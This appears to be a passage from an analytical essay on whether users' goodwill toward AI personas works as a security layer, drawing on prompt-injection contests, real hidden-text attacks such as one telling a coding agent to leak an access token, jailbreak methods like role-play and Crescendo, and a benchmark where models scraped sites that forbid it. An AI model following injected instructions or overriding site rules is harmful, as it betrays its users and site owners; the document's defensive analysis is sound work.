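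Users who post complaints or bad reviews are not attacking a safeguard, but some go further and try to get round the restriction. Kuyda told Tong that customers had learned to use Replika's models "to access certain unfiltered conversations that Replika wasn't originally built for". But the company's former head of AI said sexual role-play had been part of the business model. If he is right, some of what she described was ordinary use of the product.

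A comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English reactions to the change of model, shows that a user can feel affection for a system and still test its limits. A Japanese user recalled once pushing the system until it displayed a red warning. Fearing a ban, the user typed a dramatic farewell, but nothing happened, and "we laughed together at the false alarm". This is only one anecdote, but the user seems to have seen the warning as a threat to the friendship and the false alarm as a shared experience.

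The demand to preserve GPT-4o raises a similar problem without any rule-breaking. Some of the 976 posts in that category asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that people could run it on their own computers. This would be the surest way to stop OpenAI from taking a companion away, but OpenAI could no longer monitor those copies or add filters to them, and anyone with a copy could try to train the existing restrictions out of it.

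A devoted user who spends weekends trying to free a chatbot from its restrictions may also be harder to discourage than a bored one, because someone who believes that only this model is "Rui" can't switch to another chatbot. None of these studies measured how long attached users keep trying, so providers would have to check their own logs.

### What the users get right

Sudden changes can harm people who rely on a companion. Butterworth told Tong that the worst part was the isolation, because he didn't know how to tell anyone he was grieving. In one post that Lai quotes, a user credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. In another, a user describes losing it without notice as "a huge blow" to a creative business. Posts written for a public campaign may exaggerate, but Kuyda conceded that the abrupt change to Replika had been "incredibly hurtful". A safety measure that removes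 a lonely person's main source of comfort overnight may reduce one risk but create another.

Users can also be right about the provider's conduct. Kuyda said Replika had never promised adult content. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that users collected advertisements as proof that it had. Kuyda acknowledged a brief run of advertisements for "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures, though she didn't consider the pictures sexual. A company that sells a chatbot as a romantic partner can't put all the blame on users who object to losing one.

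A provider can accept much of this criticism and still keep the safeguard. It can announce a change in advance, explain the reason and tell users when another model is answering. Lai suggests archives of old conversations, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. How much notice a provider can give depends on the danger. A change meant to keep users from becoming too dependent can usually wait a few weeks, but a company that finds its chatbot giving out instructions for a weapon should act the same day.

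### Reporting faults

Goodwill does help safety when users report faults, tell the provider privately about a security weakness before making it public, or warn other users about a danger. Attached users may be good at some of this because people who talk to the same chatbot every day are likely to notice small changes in it. In Wu's collection, 4,540 posts were mainly about OpenAI's interventions in the model's behaviour, and users often complained in them that the model had become less capable or more rigid. These complaints were in effect fault reports, though users posted them publicly and mixed them with protest.

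The same users may be worse at noticing or reporting faults that they enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Someone who used it for reassurance might have taken the flattery for kindness. A user who finds that one of a companion's filters fails also has a reason to keep quiet, because the company would probably fix it. By contrast, the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly shared their results openly.

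The studies of Replika and GPT-4o examined complaints and demands. They didn't compare how often attached and casual users report security weaknesses, so they don't show whether attachment makes such reports more or less likely. People who dislike a provider can also make useful reports. The Replika users who collected its advertisements were angry with the company, and they produced evidence that a regulator or a new customer might want to see.

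A provider could test how attachment affects what users report by introducing two harmless faults into a companion app, only for adults who had agreed to be tested. One fault would make the chatbot forget the user's name, and the other would make it skip a routine reminder that it is an AI. If attached users reported the first fault more often than casual users did, but the second less often, the provider would know that attached users were protecting the character and not the safeguards. It would then need another way to find out when a safeguard had stopped working.

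## Whether user goodwill can count as a safety layer

Providers usually combine several safeguards so that each catches some of what the others miss. User goodwill might serve as another layer, even if users who are attached to a system sometimes don't report a broken filter. For that to work, goodwill has to reach people who would otherwise attack, and it has to reduce the risk materially. These are the third and fourth premises of the argument that a likeable system is a safer one.

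### What goodwill can do

The case for goodwill is strongest for casual misuse. Deterring casual misusers can also help reviewers catch serious attackers, even if goodwill deters no serious attackers. Suppose 5,000 people try to misuse a company's assistant in a month, five of them achieve something serious, and reviewers have time to read 1,000 of the conversations. If they choose at random, they will find one of the five on average. If a friendlier persona deters 2,500 of the casual misusers, the reviewers can read 40% of the remaining conversations instead of 20%, and they will find two of the five on average.

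This is useful when there is still time to act. A reviewer who finds a fraudulent refund can close the account and fix the weakness, but nobody can recall a leaked customer list.

Reports from users can be even more valuable, because a company may need only one to fix a fault for everyone. If 1,000 people notice a fault and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99.3%, so extra goodwill would add little. Goodwill matters more when few people notice the fault. If only 20 do, the chance of at least one report is 9.5% at the same rate, but 64% if goodwill raises each person's chance to 5%.

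But users can report only what they notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which attackers had to make an AI agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In one scenario, an attacker hid an instruction in a marketing email for the assistant to mark an urgent message about a deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary would have looked normal, so even a user who was fond of the assistant would not have known there was a problem to report.

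### A million users and one success

A short calculation shows when having fewer attackers makes a system much safer. Let N be the number of users, h the fraction who attack, and s the chance that an attacker succeeds. The expected number of successes is N × h × s. If users act independently, each has a probability hs of attacking successfully, so the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − hs)^N, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − hs)^N.

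The numbers in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Every row assumes that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success.

| Users (N) | Share who attack (h) | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.25% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 4.9% |
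| 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.025 | 2.5% |

With a million users, halving the share who attack halves the expected number of successful attacks but leaves a 91.8% chance of at least one. Cutting the share tenfold still leaves a 39% chance. To bring the chance below 5%, the company would need to reduce the number of attackers from 5,000 to about 50.

How much this matters depends on the harm. Goodwill is worth having when each successful attack adds to the damage. If customers trick a chatbot into paying refunds, half as many successes means about half the losses, and the same goes for abusive messages that a moderator has to read. But if an attacker gets an agent to email out the whole customer database, a second attacker who does the same adds little to the damage. For that kind of harm, the relevant figures are in the last column, where halving the number of attackers barely helped.

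In a deployment with 10,000 users, goodwill that halves the number of attackers also roughly halves both the expected number of successful attacks and the chance of at least one. These two figures are almost equal because success is so unlikely. A firm that gives an assistant only to its own staff has other reasons to expect restraint, since it may know who the users are and be able to discipline them.

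An appealing persona can also attract more users. If it halves the share who attack but doubles the number of users, the company still has 5,000 attackers and the same 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds, so its database is no safer. The company may still be right to prefer this outcome, because the average user is better behaved and more people benefit from the product.

In the formula, halving an attacker's chance of success (s) helps exactly as much as halving the number of attackers (h), but providers seem able to change s far more than h. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the most resistant model and 8.5% of the time against the least, a 17-fold difference. No experiment on names, descriptions or personas has come close to reducing attacks by that much. A company can also pay people to measure s before launch, but it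 can only learn h from the public afterwards.

The fourth premise therefore holds for harms that add up and for small deployments, but it mostly fails for a large system that one successful attack could compromise.

### Which attackers goodwill removes

The calculation so far favors goodwill by assuming that the attackers who gave up were as capable as those who carried on. The people most likely to stop because a chatbot seems nice are probably those who had little reason to attack it. The trolls who went after Zo wanted to embarrass Microsoft, and the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed treated any restriction as a target.

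Suppose that the 5,000 attackers consist of 4,900 casual users, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and 100 skilled ones, each with a 4.5% chance. The expected number of successes would still be about five. If a warmer persona puts off 2,500 casual users and no skilled ones, the number of attackers falls by half, but expected successes fall only from 4.99 to 4.74, and the chance of at least one success only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

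Real attackers do seem to differ this much in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of their contest. The participants were volunteers competing for a share of $40,000, so they were more skilled than a random sample of attackers would be. The gap between the best and the rest may be even wider among ordinary users, since most have never tried to break a model.

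Two safety layers work well together when the second stops what gets past the first. A filter that stops clumsy attacks is most likely to fail against skilled attackers, and goodwill probably fails against the same people, which makes it a weaker second layer. A company would overestimate its protection if it treated the two as independent and assumed that goodwill removes half of all attacks and the filter stops nearly all the rest.

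Skilled attackers can be persuaded to help defenders even if the AI's character doesn't appeal to them. The contest's organisers shared their findings with the companies whose models had been broken, so several hundred capable people spent weeks helping the defenders. Prize money and a legitimate place to send their results attracted them, even though the organisers had hidden the models' names. Inie and colleagues also found hobbyists who wanted developers to know about weaknesses. These people may feel goodwill towards the public or a well-run reporting scheme without caring about the character.

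There is little evidence that the third premise holds for skilled or determined attackers. It is more plausible for casual users, but nobody has shown in a randomised experiment that a likeable persona reduces jailbreaking even among them.

### Attacks that people repeat and share

The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that each attacker has a fixed chance of success and that one attacker's success doesn't affect another's.

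Attackers can keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest where almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, roughly 900 each, to get AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 succeeded. The researchers then tested 19 models with a selection of the successful attacks. A single attempt at each forbidden behaviour worked 20% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of the behaviours on most models. The models date from early 2025 and the attacks had already worked at least once, so a beginner facing a current model would succeed less often.

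Persistence matters even when each attempt is unlikely to work. Someone with a 0.1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A program can make thousands of attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues list several ways software already generates and refines attacks. One person whose program makes 5,000 attempts is as likely to succeed as 5,000 people who try once each. In that case, the goodwill of the other 999,999 users would hardly matter. Attackers in the 2026 contest also didn't run out of ideas, since successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end.

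Attackers also copy one another. In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too. One template with a gap for any harmful request produced 58% of the forbidden behaviours on one Google model. In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues identified strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. The chatbot logs that Zeng and colleagues studied contain duplicated texts, which show that people also paste ready-made jailbreaks outside contests.

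Copying can make goodwill either less or more useful. Suppose 5,000 attackers all paste the same text, which has a 0.1% chance of working on this system. The expected number of successes is still five, but there is a 0.1% chance that all 5,000 attackers succeed, and otherwise none do. Halving the number of attackers would halve the number of successes if the text worked, but it would not change the chance that the text works.

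Goodwill protects a system more once someone has published a working attack. If the post raises everyone's chance of success to 10%, then reducing the number of attackers from 5,000 to 2,500 would cut successes from 500 to 250. A persona may not deter the skilled person who found the attack, but it could deter many of the people who read the post. A friendly user might also report the attack. Goodwill helps when each success adds to the harm, but it helps less with a secret, because the first leak does most of the damage.

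Organised attackers, such as Zo's trolls, break the assumption more directly because hundreds of people can act on one plan at once, whatever other users think of the system.

### Attackers who never meet the persona

All of this assumes that attackers talk to the system, but many no longer need to. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no access to the conversation and only has to place text in a web page, email, document or database the agent will read. Such an attacker never interacts with the agent's friendly persona, so it can't win their goodwill.

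*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives a harmless example. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to prepare answer sheets for an algebra quiz. One version of the quiz contained a sixth problem that was invisible to people but readable by text-extraction software. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway.

Criminals have begun using the same trick. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that were designed to fool both the human recipient and an AI assistant. *Cybercriminals Turn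 to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools that would let less skilled people carry out these attacks.

In the 2025 contest, hidden instructions (indirect attacks) also worked better than open ones (direct attacks), succeeding 27.1% of the time compared with 5.7%. For actions that the agents' rules prohibited, such as unauthorised purchases, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose which method to use, so part of the gap may come from who chose indirect attacks and on which tasks. Even so, indirect attacks, which a persona can't affect, were no harder for attackers than direct attacks, which it might affect.

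The best count of real attacks comes from Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* They searched about 143 million posts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, for text that people can't see but AI agents can read. Many projects use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and almost anyone can write a post. They found 2,281 posts with hidden text meant for AI, most of it written by projects to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 posts, about one in 3.3 million of those searched, were attacks on somebody else's agent.

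One of the 43 attacks looked like an ordinary bug report about Google's Gemini coding tool. In hidden text, the attacker told the agent that looks for duplicate reports that it was in a "maintenance verification mode" and should copy out a secret access token in disguised form. About one in five of the attacks named the target's real tools or output fields, so those attackers must have read how the project had set up its agent. They cared about the agent's job and permissions, and a warmer manner probably would have made no difference.

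This is close to the worst case for goodwill, with an extremely small h and an enormous N. Almost all of those 143 million posts were innocent. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. If goodwill had prevented nine in ten attacks, about four would have remained, and that model would have carried out slightly less than one on average. Removing hidden comments before the models read the posts stopped every attack. The replays were offline, so they don't show whether any attack worked on its real target.

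The wider web has many more hidden instructions, though not all were written by criminals. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed instructions to AI systems, found by checking 1.2 billion web addresses and results from two other search services. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 to expose bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the total, which is further evidence of copying. Site owners themselves wrote about four fifths of the instructions found in the main search. Some of these owners evidently object to AI systems reading their pages at all, and giving an assistant a pleasant personality would not address that objection.

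Here too, a technical change reduced the danger more than any known change in presentation. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed up to 8% of the instructions in a page given as plain text, but between 0.2% and 1.1% when the text kept the page's structure, which let a model tell a heading from a hidden comment.

Indirect attacks also weaken the case for relying on goodwill in small deployments. A law firm's assistant may have only 200 users, all of them honest and fond of it. But if it also reads incoming email, anyone who can email the firm can try to instruct it, so N should include those people as well as the 200 users.

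Automated visitors also make N harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) cites HUMAN Security, which found that traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. The growth started from a low base, the company sells protection against bots, and most such agents are presumably doing tasks for ordinary people. But a provider can no longer assume that whoever contacts its chatbot is a person who might come to like it.

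### Honour systems

Security engineers generally assume that a defence should work even if the attacker shows no restraint. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), a mock technical standard dated 1 April, parodied defences that rely on the attacker's cooperation. It proposed that every packet of data sent over the internet carry an "evil bit", which attackers would be obliged to switch on so that firewalls could recognise their packets.

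Relying on user goodwill is less absurd than relying on the evil bit, because affection can change what people want to do, but both leave the decision to the person who might attack. The web has long used a similar arrangement in robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the standard that defines the file, states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and recommends real security measures, such as requiring a password. It also warns that listing a page in the file reveals the page's location to everyone.

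Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how well the arrangement works. In early 2025, they ran three versions of the file on one of their university's websites for two weeks each. In one they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, in another they allowed most bots into only one part of the site, and in the third they told most bots to stay out. The table shows how far several types of bot complied.

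| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Use one part of the site | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers that help websites rank in searches | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Bots collecting data for AI | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Browsers run by programs, without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Compliance generally fell as the rules became more demanding. Many bots already waited 30 seconds before anyone asked them to, so the first column partly measures habit. Kim and colleagues also weighted the averages by traffic, so a bot that obeyed an order to stay out counted for little because it made very few requests, while one that ignored the order could count thousands of times. The last row therefore understates how many bots obeyed, but it still fairly describes the effect on the website, since the disobedient bots were the ones it needed to keep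 out.

Compliance can also end when it no longer suits the visitor. The AI assistants row consisted of the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, which complied fully in early 2025 when told to stay out. In the last quarter of that year, 42% of its page requests went to sites that had blocked it, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping*. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed the promise of compliance from the bot's documentation (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI reasons that robots.txt may not apply when a person has asked for the page. That is a defensible reading of rules written for crawlers, and it shows that an honour system can fail even when nobody thinks they have done anything wrong. Users who jailbreak a companion out of affection may also believe they are doing nothing wrong.

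Compliance is also generally falling, although the figures come from TollBit, which sells tools for charging AI bots. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier rate. By the last quarter, the share was 30%. PPC Land reports a TollBit figure of about 15% for Europe in the first half of 2026, but this is the share of page-fetching bots that reached a forbidden page, not the share of requests, so it doesn't show an improvement.

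*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini et al., 2026) tested in autumn 2026 how AI companies' search tools fetched pages from websites the researchers controlled. Anthropic's tool had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never read it, and the researchers saw no sign that xAI's did. The test sites allowed every bot, so the experiment couldn't show whether Anthropic's tool would have obeyed a rule against fetching a page.

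Anthropic's model behaved very differently without that tool. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six models a simple page-fetching program and told them to copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit this. Five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, almost never refrained. When the researchers pasted in each site's rules and warned that breaking them might be illegal, Claude followed the rules 86% of the time. The 180 people tested for comparison followed the rules about as rarely as the models did. The contrast suggests that Anthropic's search tool checks robots.txt because engineers built the check into it, and that the model's own restraint would not have been enough.

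Websites are now starting to block AI bots instead of only asking them to stay away. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, began blocking AI agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements of websites new to its service. But a website would struggle to block xAI's tool, because it is hard to tell from a human visitor. Chen and colleagues found that the tool identified itself as an ordinary web browser, and that only 38 of the 100 requests they checked by hand came from hosting companies.

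## How to put purpose and persona into a threat model

Published guidance on AI security advises providers to assume that somebody will attack and to limit what an attack can achieve. This is sound advice, but the guidance includes little about who will want to attack a particular product and what they will be after, even though a provider can partly foresee both.

### What the guidance covers

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In this taxonomy, a goal is the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate, such as its privacy or the restrictions on its use. A bored teenager and a professional criminal who use the same jailbreak to get the same forbidden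 answer therefore have the same goal.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss persona as a tool for attackers in their chapter on generative AI. In a role-play attack, someone tells the model to act as a character, such as "Do Anything Now", whose behavior conflicts with the model's safeguards. They also mention users' trust, because people who trust an assistant may act on an answer that an attacker has tampered with.

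Vassilev and colleagues come close to treating motivation as a factor in one passage, where they argue that testing before release can raise the difficulty of an attack above would-be attackers' "threshold of effort or capability". A stated purpose could raise that threshold. Someone who would give up on a tax chatbot after two refusals might spend a weekend attacking a chatbot whose maker called it unbreakable.

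MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that ATLAS is now updated monthly and has gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. One entry, which the database PromptRiskDB reproduces, describes how attackers may search a company's website for technical details and staff names that help them tailor an attack. The entry does not cover whether the company's slogan makes anyone want to attack.

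The third widely used guide is the non-profit foundation OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for the current edition, but a vote by practitioners still counted for three quarters of the ranking, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the categories, which are all weaknesses or failures, such as prompt injection and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), rather than types of attacker.

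OWASP has paid more attention to users who trust a system too much. An early edition had a category called overreliance, which *LLM09* describes as trusting errors that a model presents with authority. OWASP later renamed the category misinformation, which Respan says moved the focus from users' behaviour to the model's output. But *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* still discusses overreliance, warns about chatbots that seem more expert than they are, and advises companies to be specific about a system's intended field of use. OWASP therefore treats the stated purpose as a safeguard against misplaced trust, but not against attack.

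A general guide can reasonably leave out attackers' motives, because it has to serve thousands of products and a defence that stops a capable attacker works whatever the motive. But a provider also has to decide which attacks to test first, how many moderators to hire and which complaints to read, and knowing what kinds of users to expect helps with those decisions.

### One model, three products

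Suppose three organisations build products on the same language model. A tax authority puts it on its website to help people with their tax returns, a start-up sells it as a romantic companion, and another firm advertises it as an "uncensored" assistant. The model and its safety training are the same, but each product has its own instructions, data and tools. The tax helper can read a logged-in user's records and uploaded documents. The companion stores months of intimate conversation. The uncensored assistant can search the web and has few extra filters, though its owner still forbids help with weapons that could kill thousands.

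Each provider should first list what it could lose. According to MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage*, leaked information can come from training data, data sources connected to the model or other users. The tax authority's most sensitive asset is therefore probably its taxpayers' records, and the start-up's is probably its customers' conversations. The companion's character is also an asset, and Replika's customers seem to have valued their companions' characters more than anything else the company sold. For the uncensored assistant, the people with most to lose may be non-users, such as someone a user wants to harass.

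The guides differ on whether the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave, belongs on the list. MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* calls it valuable intellectual property. According to Respan, OWASP says nobody should treat it as a secret or rely on it for security. Both views make sense here. The start-up might regret a competitor copying its companion's personality, but telling a model that it is a discreet tax adviser won't keep anyone's records safe.

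The next list covers the people whom the stated purpose will attract, offend or challenge, and it takes more guesswork. The tax helper will mostly attract people who want to fill in a form, along with a few who want to pay less than they owe and some thieves looking for other people's records. It may offend people who wanted to speak to an official. It also gives journalists and pranksters a challenge, because getting a government chatbot to recommend tax fraud would make a good story.

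The companion will attract people looking for affection or sexual role-play, some of them children. A few may enjoy humiliating a character that can't leave, as some of Zo's users did, and others may love it and try to free it from its restrictions. The uncensored assistant will attract people whose requests other assistants have refused. Its slogan also makes any refusal a broken promise, so enthusiasts may look for its limits and critics may try to show that it is dangerous.

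Each provider can then list what each group would attack. Thieves who want tax records attack the deployment and its owner, so making the tax helper friendlier would not stop them. Bullies attack a companion's character, while users trying to rescue it attack its safeguards. If the start-up recorded both groups as hostile users, it might respond to the rescuers by making the character more lovable, which could give them another reason to continue.

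The provider then separates harms that add up over time from those that a single successful attack could cause. Wrong answers about tax allowances add up, while one leak of the whole database could do most of the possible damage. Dangerous knowledge inside the model needs separate treatment because all three products share it. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can try each product and use whichever provides them first. Well-behaved taxpayers therefore don't reduce this risk if the uncensored assistant is easier to break, and the model's developer has to consider the three releases together.

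### Defences first, goodwill last

The provider should set its defences as if users had no goodwill. Vassilev and colleagues describe designing systems on the assumption that a model "can and will produce malicious output if it is exposed to malicious actors". OWASP's 2026 advice, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to restrict what the model can do.

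For the tax helper, this means ordinary software, not the model, checks who has logged in and fetches only that person's records. An official or a fixed rule approves any refund. The authority also treats uploaded documents as untrusted, since anyone who sends a taxpayer an invoice could hide instructions in it. The start-up stores each customer's memories where other customers' conversations can't reach them. It also plans for people who pretend to be suicidal, because Microsoft had to withdraw Zo's helpline after trolls abused it. The uncensored assistant needs a separate filter for the few subjects its owner forbids. That filter may not be enough, since Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems can fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

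The provider records what goodwill might add only after that. The table shows the result for the three products, and its last column shows whether each entry rests on evidence or judgement.

| Entry | Tax helper | Romantic companion | "Uncensored" assistant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive asset | Taxpayers' records | Intimate conversations | The safety of people its users target | Judgement |
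| Likely attackers | Thieves, tax cheats, pranksters | Bullies, devoted users who oppose restrictions | People refused elsewhere, critics | Evidence from similar products for the companion; mostly judgement for the others |
| Main object of attack | The deployment and its owner | The character and the safeguards | The remaining safeguards | Judgement |
| Harm that adds up | Wrong advice | Distress after sudden changes | Harassing messages about other people | Evidence from Replika for the companion; judgement for the others |
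| Harm that needs one success | Leak of all records | Leak of all conversations | Leak of users' searches | Judgement |
| Dangerous knowledge in the model | Same | Same | Same | Follows from using one model |
| Route for hidden instructions | Uploaded documents | Files and links that users share | Web pages | Evidence from contests and real attacks |
| Goodwill assumed in the defences | None | None | None | Design rule |
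| What goodwill may add | Reports of wrong answers | Reports of changes in character | Little, since users may welcome a missing limit | Judgement |

A system's stated purpose and persona change who is likely to attack it, what the attackers want and which faults users might report. The information the model contains stays the same, and defences must still work without relying on users' goodwill. Hidden instructions threaten all three products, though by different routes.

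Entries based on judgement are still useful for low-stakes, reversible decisions, such as which attacks to test first, but they are a poor reason to remove a defence. If the tax authority wrongly expects pranksters, it wastes a few days of testing. If it wrongly expects honesty and drops the identity check, it could expose everyone's records.

A threat model should also include the harm that users' goodwill can cause. People may trust a chatbot on a government website more than its accuracy warrants and copy its mistakes into their tax returns. OWASP gives the example of Air Canada, which a customer successfully sued after its chatbot misinformed travellers with no attacker involved. A tax authority that makes its chatbot seem more caring and expert should therefore check whether users verify the chatbot's answers less often.

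### When the persona changes

Security teams usually review a system again when its software changes. Vassilev and colleagues recommend continuing to evaluate models after release, because new attacks, further data or improved capabilities may change the results. A change in a system's stated purpose or persona is another reason to evaluate it again, since a new persona can bring new attackers even if the model stays the same.

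If the start-up stops its companion from engaging in sexual role-play, the customers who most wanted to protect the character will have a reason to attack the safeguard. Replika had 250,000 paying users when it made a similar change. If 1% had tried to get round it, the company would have faced 2,500 people with a strong motive and detailed knowledge of how the chatbot normally behaved. The tax authority could give people a different reason to attack, a public challenge, by renaming its helper TaxGuard and boasting that nobody can fool it.

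A provider should also redo the analysis when it withdraws a product. Zo inherited trolls from Tay, and some of GPT-4o's defenders asked OpenAI to release the model's weights. The provider should consider where the retired product's users will go and what they will ask for. The best time to do this is before the announcement, while it can still change the wording, the notice period and what it offers users in return. If a new persona requires new instructions to the model, the provider should also repeat its jailbreak tests, because those instructions may change what the model refuses.

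### Responding to abuse

A threat model should also specify what the system does when someone abuses it. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked people which replies to sexual harassment they found appropriate. The researchers wrote 109 typical abusive messages, based on real conversations with American customers, and sent them to 17 chatbots and voice assistants, including five adult chatbots for comparison. They collected 2,441 replies, which 472 online workers helped to rate.

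Raters gave polite refusals the highest average score, 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Silence scored 0.45, telling the user off scored 0.42, and flirting and insulting the user back both scored 0.34. After sexual demands, however, raters slightly preferred replies that avoided a direct answer (0.48) to polite refusals (0.47). Raters aged 45 and over scored jokes lower (0.31) than younger groups did (0.43 to 0.45). Few commercial assistants followed the strategy that raters liked best. Alexa refused politely 2% of the time and Cortana 17%, compared with 31% for Alley, a chatbot for language learners.

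These ratings suit the tax helper better than the companion. Cercas Curry and Rieser defined an appropriate reply as one that would be acceptable at work, and they excluded raters who usually gave high scores to the adult chatbots' sexual replies. This was a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it may also have removed some people who would buy a romantic companion. More importantly, the raters were onlookers, and a reply that seems appropriate to them may not stop the person who sent the abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser say the real test has to involve people using the system.

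Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) came closer to that in *Empathy Is All You Need*. Ninety-eight people spoke to three voice assistants, which responded to abuse by avoiding it, showing empathy or attacking back. Participants felt guiltier and less angry after talking to the empathetic assistant than after the other two. If guilt restrains people, empathy might reduce abuse. But the researchers had assigned each participant a type of abuse, such as insults or threats. Cercas Curry and Rieser had already criticised an earlier study by Chin and Yi because its participants abused the system on instruction. People who insult a machine because a researcher asked them to may feel guilty more easily than people who do it for fun, and a bully who wants to break a character down might enjoy an emotional reply.

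A system can also end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer apps, mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare that matters. Claude was to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user had failed, or when the user asked it to end the chat. It was not to do so when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature. In the scripted tests by Guey and colleagues, a later model, Claude Fable 5, never ended a conversation, although four hostile messages may be too few to justify a last resort. To judge whether the feature reduces abuse, researchers would need to know how often Claude uses it and what users do after it ends a chat.

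Ending a conversation is a weak defence against jailbreaks. Under Anthropic's design, the user could immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Many jailbreaks also contain no abuse, so they would not trigger a feature that responds to insults. Vassilev and colleagues describe one called Crescendo, in which someone leads the model towards forbidden material through a series of messages that seem harmless.

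The three products therefore need different policies. The tax helper should probably refuse to engage with the insult, answer the tax question and offer a human official, because people can't take their tax return to a competitor. If the authority bans an abusive user, it has to provide another way to file. A companion that leaves without warning could hurt a lonely customer, as Zo did by seeming unkind, so it might first say what will make it leave. Users of the uncensored assistant may swear routinely, so its owner would need to look for threats and for abuse aimed at real people. These policies are judgements, since the effects of apologies and timeouts on abusive users are still uncertain.

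### A field test

To test whether a description affects attacks, a provider could randomly assign users different descriptions of the same product. The tax authority, for example, could show some new users a plain introduction ("answers questions about income tax") and others a warm one ("here to help you get your tax right"). It would assign descriptions by account, so that nobody saw both, and use the same model version and system prompt for both groups. It would have to keep the warm wording out of the system prompt because it might change the replies.

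Every description would have to be true, so the test couldn't directly compare the three products. The authority can't honestly tell some taxpayers that its helper is a lover or has no restrictions. The test would also measure only how a description affects people who have already arrived. To find out whom a description attracts, a company could randomly assign advertisements to towns and compare the people who sign up.

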